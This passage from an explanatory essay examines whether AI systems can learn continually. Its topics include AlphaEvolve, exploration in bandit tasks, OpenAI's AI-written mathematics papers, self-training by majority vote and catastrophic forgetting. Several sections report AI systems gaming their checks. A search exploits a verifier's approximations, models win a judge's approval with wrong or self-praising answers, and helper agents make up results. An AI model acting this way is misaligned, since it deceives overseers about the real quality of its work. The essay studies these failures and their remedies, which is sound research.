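Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. For instance, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. The previous record was 592. Inside Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. It also made one of the routines used to train Gemini 23% faster,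 which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Other people have since built on the 48-multiplication method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the other operations, such as additions, to 204, but does not claim the method runs faster on a computer. This is open-ended accumulation of the kind Byrnes describes, but much of it happened in the mathematical literature, outside AlphaEvolve.

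### What remains after a run

Gemini's weights did not change while AlphaEvolve was running. Everything the system learned went into its database of programs. When the researchers removed the database and had the model start from the same initial program each time, the results were worse on both problems they tested. But a database of programs for packing spheres is of little use for scheduling jobs, and the model itself is no better at either task after the run. Novikov and colleagues call training the next generation of models on AlphaEvolve's successes "a natural next step". The 1% saving in training time did feed back into Gemini, through engineers and over months.

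People also did more of the work than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and always got much better results when the user was an expert on the problem. In a search for small Nikodym sets (sets of points that satisfy a condition on the lines through them), AlphaEvolve got stuck well short of the known record. The researchers then told it how small a set was possible, without saying how to build one, and it immediately found much better sets and eventually matched the record.

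This team usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. Writing a verifier is evidently part of the research, and here people did it.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited approximations in the verifier instead of solving the problem. A problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, for example, but a computer can check it at only a finite number of points. The researchers think AlphaEvolve is excellent at finding results that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had had the time to look for, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

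One of their projects combined several models and verifiers. AlphaEvolve found a general construction for a problem about sets containing a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. The full process succeeded in three dimensions, but the four-dimensional proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

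A final score shows little about how the loop reached it. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected the full records of 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four similar systems. The most common change was adjusting a number in the program, but changes to its overall structure were among the most likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. On the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six steps removed from the starting one, so most of the 100 rounds did not lead to it.

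These runs also show how much an imperfect test can mislead. On the programming tasks, the systems could see their scores on public tests, and the researchers later rescored the programs on private ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, where another system, OpenEvolve, gained 1,606.

The loop is still important. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method does not depend on one company's secrets. But the method accumulates solutions only to a problem that somebody has already turned into a score, and six useful steps are far less than what mathematicians accumulate in a century.

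### Choosing which experiment to run

A verifier only evaluates experiments, so the system still has to choose which ones to run. Researchers often study this choice with *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A player faces several buttons that pay out with different, unknown probabilities and must decide when to try other buttons and when to stick with the best one so far.

A learner can easily stop exploring too soon, even when all its feedback is accurate. Suppose one button gives a reward 60% of the time and another 40%. A player presses each once, then always presses the one with the better average. There is a $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$ chance that the better button gives no reward on its first press and the worse one does. The better button then has an average of zero, and the worse button's average always stays above zero, so the player never presses the better button again.

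Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave simple problems of this sort to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, with the problem description and the results so far in the context window. Across many prompt wordings, only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt told it to reason step by step and included a summary of past results that another program had prepared. They concluded that more complicated settings might require further training.

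Those models are now very old, but later work found related weaknesses. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models whose prompts did not tell them to explore often settled early on a worse button. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately and found reasoning models most promising for exploiting what is already known. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that what the options' names mean biases which ones a model tries. This background knowledge helps if the names are informative, but if they are misleading, the model may never run the experiment that would correct it.

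### Games with unknown rules

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, requires a broader kind of exploration. An agent enters an unfamiliar game and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the games. At release, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. On 3 September the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% on a second scaffold that used context-management features designed by OpenAI.

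The same model produced both September scores, so the 37-point gap between them came from how the scaffold handled the agent's history. An agent that works out what a switch does needs that discovery to still be in its context window when it next meets one. Much of what looked like an inability to learn the games was apparently a failure to retain what the model had learned while playing. This supports the expectation that agents will improve with better memory. OpenAI's engineers also deserve some of the credit for the 99.9%, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models.

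The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from three models, each with new weights from its developer. No single model made that gain by playing. Within six months, companies trained models that were far better at learning by experiment, which removes what had looked like a serious obstacle to the learning loop. The scores also do not measure whether an agent that has worked out 50 games would work out the next one any faster.

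### The mathematics manuscripts

Open mathematical problems seem to be a cleaner test of whether AI can go beyond what people know, but an old result is easy to mistake for a new one. In 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, said "open" there meant only that he did not know of a solution.

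OpenAI made a much larger claim a year later, on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, with results on 372 groups of problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns what approximate answers computers can find efficiently, and of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

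Verification is incomplete. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit. The independent group of mathematicians that advised on the release has not endorsed the results.

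Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have not been checked in Lean. This distinction seems sensible, because the 42% that Lean has checked have passed a nearly perfect verifier, provided the formal statements are right. The others have so far passed mainly the model's own judgement and whatever checks OpenAI made.

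The sign error is a small example of what happens when a system accumulates results without a verifier. It invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and two others used a construction that depended on it. The damage is easy to trace across three manuscripts, but it would be much harder to repair if hundreds of later proofs had relied on the first manuscript.

Even a correct proof may be hard for people to build on. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. This may be less of an obstacle for an AI system, because once a theorem has been proved in Lean, a program can use it in another proof whether or not anyone understands why it is true.

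It is also unclear how much of the loop the model ran. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suggested that the model had posed them itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the system was doing some of the work in the highest tier of the *Continual Learning Exam*, where an agent chooses its own research problems. Other people may also have contributed more than they intended. A month earlier, the same model had produced OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Two mathematicians who had been working on that problem alleged that the company used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denied.

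### A new result and a lasting gain

If most of these proofs hold up, the old objection that language models can only repeat what people already know no longer holds in mathematics. But a system can prove a new theorem without becoming a better mathematician. A model with fixed weights could solve 372 groups of problems one after another and be no better at solving the next one than it was at the start. Its ability to go beyond human knowledge would have come from its training. This is closer to the generalisation Soares describes than to the learning Byrnes describes.

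There are two obvious ways to turn the results into a lasting gain. The developers could give the model a library of its own theorems, or they could train the next model on the proofs, as DeepMind trained AlphaZero on its games. Verified proofs are excellent training material, because they are new and almost certainly correct. (A system can also update its weights while it works on a single hard problem, which belongs with other changes to the weights.)

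A fair test of the library would give two copies of the model the same new problems and let only one use the earlier results. If that copy solved more problems, the library would have made the system more capable. If it then produced theorems that helped with still more problems, the parameter $a$ in the earlier toy calculation would be clearly above zero. According to Fakti.bg, OpenAI plans to describe in future releases how its proofs depend on one another. Long chains of proofs that rest on the model's own earlier theorems would be much better evidence for the learning loop than many separate proofs.

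Mathematics also suits this kind of learning because checking work takes much less effort than doing it by hand. Mint reports that the Navier–Stokes solution took the model about 88 hours to develop and another 17 to formalise and verify. A biologist could not expect to find out within 17 hours whether a newly designed drug works.

### Laboratory science

Novikov and colleagues left out tasks that need manual experiments because AlphaEvolve requires an automatic score. A laboratory also has a kind of verifier, since a reaction either produces more of the desired chemical or it doesn't. But each test takes time, which limits how fast the system can learn, and the measurements are never exact.

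Noise is a particular danger to a system that keeps whatever scores best. Suppose it tests 100 versions of an enzyme that are all equally good, and the measurements follow a bell curve around the true value. The best reading will, on average, be about 2.5 standard deviations too high. The system will record a large improvement where there is none, and may base its next 100 versions on one that is no better than the rest. Measuring the winner again exposes the mistake but uses up experiments. To detect a real difference of one standard deviation, a conventional comparison needs about 16 measurements of each version, and detecting a difference half that size takes four times as many.

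When tests are this expensive, choosing them well matters far more than it does in a search through millions of programs. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five leading models choose experiments in protein engineering, chemical synthesis and other fields. The researchers used seven sets of published results, so they could look up the outcome of each experiment a model chose. The models beat the best standard statistical method on two of the seven sets, but no way of running them beat it convincingly overall.

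The researchers varied how much chemical information the prompts gave the models. One version included the real names and properties of the ingredients, and another used only meaningless labels. On average, the chemical information helped about as much as one extra batch of experiments, though the uncertainty was large enough that it may not have helped at all. It sometimes did harm, as when the protein name "TrpB" led GPT-5.4 to choose too many building blocks of one type, even though they were worse than average for this task.

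Akke and colleagues found that newer models overreacted to the first results, although models with so much background knowledge might be expected to ignore surprising data. The models largely replaced their initial expectations and then chose further experiments very close to those they had already seen. They mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning and seem to have been trying to do so, but their choices covered less of the range of possibilities than a simple method that changes one ingredient of the best recipe at random. In an earlier study by Gupta and colleagues, open-source models had seemed to ignore the data, since they did no worse when the researchers shuffled the experimental results at random.

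When the researchers removed the record of past experiments from the context window, the models explored again. This is a problem for an agent that is supposed to learn from its notes, because the record it uses to see what worked also keeps it from exploring. In a real laboratory, the agent would also have to cope with failed procedures and contaminated samples, which a table of finished results leaves out.

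Pope allows that AI could improve quickly by gathering its own data, but Byrnes objects that Pope treats data as the bottleneck. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes compares experiments to fuel and judgement to the engine and steering wheel, and notes that some scientists have always made far more lasting progress per measurement than others. The results of Akke and colleagues support his view that choosing experiments well is important, but they do not suggest that the models tested had the judgement he has in mind. The researchers gave some of the models a tool that ran the standard statistical methods and reported where the uncertainty was greatest. The tool made the models' choices somewhat more adventurous but did not reliably improve their results.

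## Judging ideas where nothing outside gives the answer

Mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof assistants, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he argues that discernment still matters now that anyone can download a proof assistant like Lean for free, because nothing like Lean exists for moral philosophy, macroeconomics, military strategy, law or running a business. A system that could learn only from verifiers might go very far in mathematics and programming but make no progress in these other fields.

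### What Byrnes adds to Pope's condition

Pope's condition, that a system must be better at judging its outputs than at producing good ones, does not require a verifier. The system could generate many outputs, score them itself and train on the best.

Byrnes accepts the condition but thinks Pope underrates human discernment, which improves even when nobody supplies the answers. People who spend years thinking about mathematics get much better at sensing which ideas are plausible and important. Discernment also guides the choice of experiments, so Byrnes rejects the idea, which he reads into Pope, that counting an AI's new datasets and training runs could measure how far it has gone beyond human knowledge. Often a researcher needs no new measurements, because the data are already in published papers that nobody has analysed well.

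He also separates discernment from quickness. The mathematician Alexander Grothendieck wrote that he felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas as if at play. But he was famous for his sense of which concepts were right, and he used it to rebuild the foundations of much of his subject. Language models absorb ideas extremely quickly, but that is not much evidence of discernment.

Byrnes imagines a cynic who replies that people have little discernment either. The cynic says the subjects Byrnes lists as lacking ground truth are almost exactly the ones that have made no appreciable progress in fifty years. Where they did progress, the cynic argues, it was because bad ideas failed in practice. Armies dropped old strategies after catastrophic defeats, and badly run companies went bankrupt. Byrnes sees some truth in this but considers it much too strong. He adds that his argument about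 the learning loop holds either way.

This is a short answer to a serious objection. His best example, mathematics, is unusually favourable. Anyone with the training can check a proof line by line, and a false theorem will often eventually contradict something else. Moral philosophers have no comparable way to catch a mistake. Mathematics is good evidence that discernment *can* be enough, but weak evidence of how far discernment would take an AI system in law or economics.

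### Why there could be a threshold

An invented example shows how much depends on the quality of judgement. Suppose an agent keeps coming up with candidate lessons, and a share $b$ of them are good. It keeps a good lesson with probability $s$ and a bad one with probability $f$. If a bad lesson does as much harm as a good one does good, the agent's knowledge changes by

$$b s - (1-b) f$$

per candidate, so it grows only if $bs$ is larger than $(1-b)f$.

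Suppose 30% of the candidates are good and the agent keeps 80% of those. If it also keeps 10% of the bad ones, the net gain per candidate is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.1 = +0.17. If it keeps 40% of the bad ones, the net gain is 0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04. The agent's ideas are equally good in both cases, but in the second its knowledge gets worse the longer it works.

The break-even point is at $f = 0.24/0.7$, or about 34%. An agent that goes from keeping 36% of its bad ideas to keeping 32% has hardly changed, but further work now helps it instead of harming it. The change would not look dramatic at first, because the gain per candidate is tiny just after crossing the break-even point. That point is lower on harder problems, where good ideas are rarer. If only 5% of candidates are good, the agent can keep only about 4% of the bad ones before further work starts to harm it.

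Pope's condition is easier to meet than this one. In the failing case, good lessons make up 30% of the candidates but 46% of what the agent keeps (0.24 out of 0.52). The agent's judgement therefore helps, and a model trained on the kept answers might well improve. But more than half of the kept lessons are wrong, so an agent that treats each one as a fact and builds on it would fail.

The example also suggests how discernment could improve without ground truth. People solving a crossword judge each new word by the letters already in the grid, so their judgement improves as the grid fills. Suppose a bad idea has an even chance of agreeing by accident with any one fact the agent already knows. If the agent can check ideas against only one fact, half the bad ones survive and, with the other numbers unchanged, its knowledge shrinks. With two facts, a quarter survive and the result is +0.065.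 With three, an eighth survive and it is about +0.15. Each gain makes the next one easier, but only if most of what the agent already accepts is right, because an error it treats as settled makes it reject correct ideas that conflict with it.

### Marking one's own work

Language models did poorly in early tests of whether they could judge their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. When the researchers used the true answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, GPT-3.5's score on school mathematics problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When the model had to judge its answers without that help, its score fell to 74.7% after two rounds, and its score on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

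GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% after it reviewed its answers. Improving through review is especially hard for a strong model, because most of its answers are already right and changing them can only make them worse. GPT-4 initially got nine of 200 questions wrong. Even if its review had fixed all nine, spoiling 5% of the right answers would have cancelled the gain.

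These models are now very old, and *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) took the opposite position within a year. Newer models that reason at length do catch some of their own slips along the way. The more durable contribution came from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, who turned Pope's condition into something that researchers can measure. A model answers each question 128 times and scores every answer, and the researchers discard the answers with low scores. The *generation-verification gap* is then

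$$\text{gap} = \text{accuracy of the answers kept} - \text{accuracy of all the answers}$$

In the failing example above, the gap would be 46 − 30 = 16 percentage points.

The gap varied widely between tasks. On trivia questions it was below one point for every model size tested, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, a model with 72 billion parameters got 8.8% of its answers right, but about 26% of the answers it kept were right. The smaller models in the same family had no useful gap on sudoku, although checking a finished grid is easy for a person. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but few checked sudokus. So even where checking is easier than solving in principle, the model has to be able to do the checking.

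Scale helped when answers were scored in a suitable way. The gap, as a share of the possible improvement, rose steadily with the computing power used in pre-training. But when Song and colleagues kept the same judge and used a stronger model to produce the answers, the gap shrank, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. A system that gets better at producing ideas must therefore also get better at judging them just to keep the same gap.

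Judgement did not keep up over repeated rounds of self-training, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models' answers also became less varied. The models got better at answering on the first attempt, but with many attempts per problem, they solved fewer problems than before. Song and colleagues think the models couldn't recognise rare right answers, and so trained themselves out of giving them.

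### Learning from a majority vote

A model can also judge its answers by answering a question several times and choosing the most common answer. Huang and colleagues found that when GPT-3.5 answered each math problem nine times, the most common answer was right 88.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. When copies of the model debated one another, using the same number of responses, they were right 83.0% of the time.

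*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns voting into a training method called test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Training then rewards attempts that match it. Since nobody has to supply answers, the model can train on a test's questions before taking it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME competition. Training on one mathematics test also improved scores on others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same model's score fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%.

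The AIME result is surprising because the model's most common answer was right on only 37% of the questions when training began. Zuo and colleagues explain it by what they call a "Lucky Hit", in which an attempt gets the correct reward even though the vote picked the wrong answer. Suppose the right answer is 15, and in ten attempts the model says 12 three times, 15 once and six other numbers once each. The vote picks 12, but the six other numbers are also wrong and correctly get no reward, so six of the ten rewards are right. On the AIME, the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the model's attempts at first, and 92% of the rewards were right.

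That 92% makes the method look better than it is. When the majority answer is wrong, only wrong attempts earn a reward, and at the start the majority was wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions. The useful lessons must have come mostly from the remaining third, and some of them were probably not about mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues trained an even smaller model on easy problems, its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so before training the model may often have rambled until it ran out of room. Learning to stop and state an answer raises the score a lot, but it only elicits ability the model already had.

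The model did more than learn to repeat its own majority answer, though. On another competition test, a small model ended more than 20 points above the score its original votes would have earned. Zuo and colleagues argue that better answers lead to better votes, which lead to better answers, and they write of "unbounded lifelong learning". But their results suggest a limit, since gains fell from about 45 points on the easiest problems to 17 on the hardest, which they attribute to the model not knowing enough to start with. Byrnes is interested in the hardest problems of all, those whose answers nobody knows yet.

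### When the reward stops tracking the truth

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran almost the same method for longer and on more problems. At first the model improved about as fast as one trained on the true answers. On a set of 17,398 fairly hard problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. By the end it was writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the question. This happened because the method rewarded the model for agreeing with itself, which it could always do by repeating one answer.

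This is close to what Byrnes expected of a model that trains on its own conclusions. The votes were a fairly good guide at first, but training changed the model until they no longer were.

Something similar can happen on a single question. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards, becomes more popular and wins the next vote by a wider margin. Taking more votes does not solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates bad luck in a small sample from cases in which the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives a certain wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, the right answer may win a vote over ten attempts by chance, but the wrong one will almost certainly win over a thousand. The votes all come from the same model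 and share its mistakes, so they are a much weaker check than the crossing words in a crossword.

According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), making the model's answers more random only changes how fast it settles on the answer it gave most often at the start. A bonus for rare answers can prevent this collapse, but a fixed bonus works only if developers add it before the training algorithm rescales the rewards.

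Using a model as the judge, instead of a vote, creates a different weakness, because the model being trained can learn to win the judge's approval without doing better work. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards when an evaluator answered questions about its solutions favourably. It improved at first, but with much longer training it learned to write wrong solutions that the evaluator approved of, and its accuracy dropped sharply while its reward kept rising. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trains a model to simulate the environments that AI agents work in. That model raised its score with the judge by adding remarks that praised its own work, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated".

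Most of the remedies bring back some ground truth. Shafayat and colleagues could stop training near the peak by testing the model on a held-out 1% of the problems with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, true answers for 1% of the training prompts were enough to prevent the collapse. The *Qwen-AgentWorld* team based part of the reward on a fixed rule that praise could not influence.

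The 1% figures are relevant to the cynic's objection because they suggest that a system may need few real-world outcomes to keep its judgement accurate, even though outcomes such as bankruptcies and lost wars are rare and expensive. The comparison is imperfect, because a sample of mathematics problems closely resembles the rest of the set, whereas a bankruptcy in one industry may be a poor guide to running a company in another.

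Two other remedies don't require knowing the correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues delayed the collapse by training only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most. They also tried collecting all the votes from the original model before training and never updating them. Training became much more stable, and the model did about as well as it had with updated votes. If the model's judgement had been improving along with its ability, freezing the votes should have made it perform worse. In this experiment, then, the model's growing ability added little to its power to judge. The evidence is mixed, though, because Zuo and colleagues reported that votes improved as training went on.

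*ConsistRM* (2026) trains the judge directly by rewarding verdicts that are consistent with the judge's other verdicts, including those from earlier rounds of training. Of these methods, it is probably the closest to discernment that improves without ground truth. But a mistake the judge makes every time is also consistent, so removing it requires something in addition to consistency.

### Judgement in research

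The mathematics problems in these experiments all had right answers, but the researchers withheld them. Research also involves judging whether an experiment would settle a question, whether a result is interesting and when to give up on an approach. Developers hope that judgement learned on checkable problems will carry over to these decisions. Byrnes thinks it did carry over to new problems in science and mathematics, although he had heard that early reasoning models got slightly worse at poetry.

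Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on the questions behind two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, got each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on model calls, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers and gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

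The agents had no trouble with the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. Their opening ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the authors had started with. But they struggled to decide which ideas to keep. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours, based on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap".

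In the toy example, this looks more like a low $s$ than a high $f$, since the agents seem to have thrown away promising ideas. A low $s$ can be just as damaging. An agent that keeps only 10% of its bad ideas but also only 20% of its good ones scores 0.06 − 0.07 = −0.01, which is below the threshold even though the agent is very strict.

The agents also had a critic, a separate copy of the model that read each draft as a conference reviewer would. In fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but it listed the most serious ones among many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims, but neither agent started over, though both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

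Kirgis and colleagues see a generation-verification gap here, which developers might exploit by training models on such reviews. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked equally perceptive. The experiment shows that the critic rarely passes bad work but not that it would recognise good work, and a system needs a critic that can do both if it is to learn from the reviews. The critic was also too generous, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the researchers rejected outright.

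The agents were apparently much better at spotting wrong numbers than at recognizing when a project was going wrong. When a new result seemed to overturn one agent's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents made up or misreported results, and the main agent had caught all five.

Two papers are a very small sample, and there are reasons to expect harsh reviews. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the core team say they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not simply report that they had failed. But the reviews were so negative that bias is unlikely to explain them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in its own company's scaffold, also made most of the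 same mistakes on one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the work with Fable 5 and Opus 5.

Each agent carried out only one project, so none of this tests Byrnes's claim that judgement improves with practice. The nearest evidence Kirgis and colleagues cite is from a complex board game. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a scratchpad to record the lessons they learned, and the models played no better after 30 attempts. A direct test would give one agent a long series of research projects, letting it keep its notes but withholding the reviews. If it chose its later projects better than a copy without the notes did, its judgement would have improved the way Byrnes says a mathematician's does.

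## Changing the weights after release

In the board-game test, the models wrote down their lessons but kept the same weights, and they failed to improve. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that real expertise requires changes inside the learner. Developers already know how to make such changes, since training works by adjusting the weights. It is harder to keep adjusting them in a model that people are using, with material nobody has prepared, and without damaging what the model can already do.

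### What an update involves

Suppose a coding assistant works on thousands of projects in a day, and its developers want to improve it overnight. They first have to choose which sessions to train on, because many are repetitive and some contain mistakes that the assistant shouldn't repeat. Then they have to turn each session into a training signal. One easy signal is whether the user accepted a suggestion. If an accepted suggestion earns 2 points, a rejected one costs 1 point and silence earns nothing, a suggestion with probability $p$ of acceptance is worth, on average,

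$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

points. Training on this signal teaches the assistant to speak up only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of acceptance. That is useful, but users sometimes accept code that doesn't work, and the bug may turn up a month after the update.

The developers also have to decide which weights to change and by how much. Before they release the new version, they need to test it on old tasks as well as new ones, and they should keep the previous version in case the update does harm.

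Cursor, a company that makes coding software, has trained Composer, the model behind its coding agent, by reinforcement learning on real user sessions, with updates as often as every five hours. The law professor Wilf-Townsend noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025) that the company also updates its Tab model several times a day. So weight changes from everyday use are practical, at least for a specialised product. But Cursor's engineers designed the procedure, and programming gives them unusually quick and plentiful feedback. The developers of an assistant that drafts contracts might wait years to find out whether a clause held up in court.

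### Why new lessons damage old ones

Training on new material can cause catastrophic forgetting because the same weights serve many abilities. A model with two weights is enough to show the problem. It predicts

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and starts with both weights at 1. In the old task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2, which the model gives. In the new task, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3, but the model answers 1. Training on the new task alone raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ where it was, because $w_2$ has no effect on this input. The model now gets the new task right, but its answer to the old one has gone from 2 to 4.

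The model could have done both tasks with weights of 3 and −1. Training missed that solution because fitting the new example did not require preserving the old answer. A large language model has billions of weights, each involved in many abilities, so the damage is much harder to predict. Transformer reports that researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in tiny models more than 35 years ago, and that there is some evidence that it is worse in larger language models.

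The most direct remedy is *replay*, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. In the toy model, training on both examples together leads to 3 and −1. Developers don't have to replay all the old material, but they need a good sample of it, and every update takes more computation.

*Adapters* leave the original weights alone and add a small correction that developers can train. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), replaces a grid of weights $W$ with

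$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ is a tall, thin grid and $A$ is a short, wide one. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, and adds that turning a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual would take an unwieldy number of notes.

Developers can always undo the update because the original weights are still there. But the model can still lose old abilities while an adapter is switched on. In the toy model, an adapter that adds 2 to $w_1$ produces the same wrong answer of 4 on the old task. A system with many adapters therefore also needs a way to select which ones to use.

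Another approach is to change only weights that the old tasks rarely use. Suppose the toy model has a third weight, which starts at zero. The old input is (1, 1, 0) and the new one is (1, 0, 1). Raising the third weight to 2 solves the new task and leaves the old answer at 2. *Sparse memory layers* apply this idea to language models. They contain a large table of slots. Each piece of text activates only a few of them, and training changes only the slots that the new material activates most. When Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts this way in 2025, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA and by 89% when training could change all the weights.

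The brain seems to use a similar separation. According to *Transformer*, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually. Google's Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a model layers that update at different rates, so that fast layers can take in new information while slow ones stay stable. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and Google did not test whether it could learn new skills in real-world settings. Ali Behrouz, the lead researcher, doubted that the method was enough for continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, thought it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

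More broadly, Liu complains that people still have to give these systems neatly packaged data. A system that learned as people do would have to collect its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve.

### A model that writes its own training data

A model can take over some of the packaging. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, in which a model rewrites new material before training on it, much as a student makes notes before an exam. In their main experiment, the system goes through four steps:

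1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a "self-edit".
2. An ordinary program trains the model on the self-edit, using a LoRA adapter.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The self-edits that led to the best answers become examples for training the model to write better self-edits.

In the first three steps, the model learns about one passage, and in the fourth it learns how to prepare passages for its own training. The researchers ran this process twice, each time with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage.

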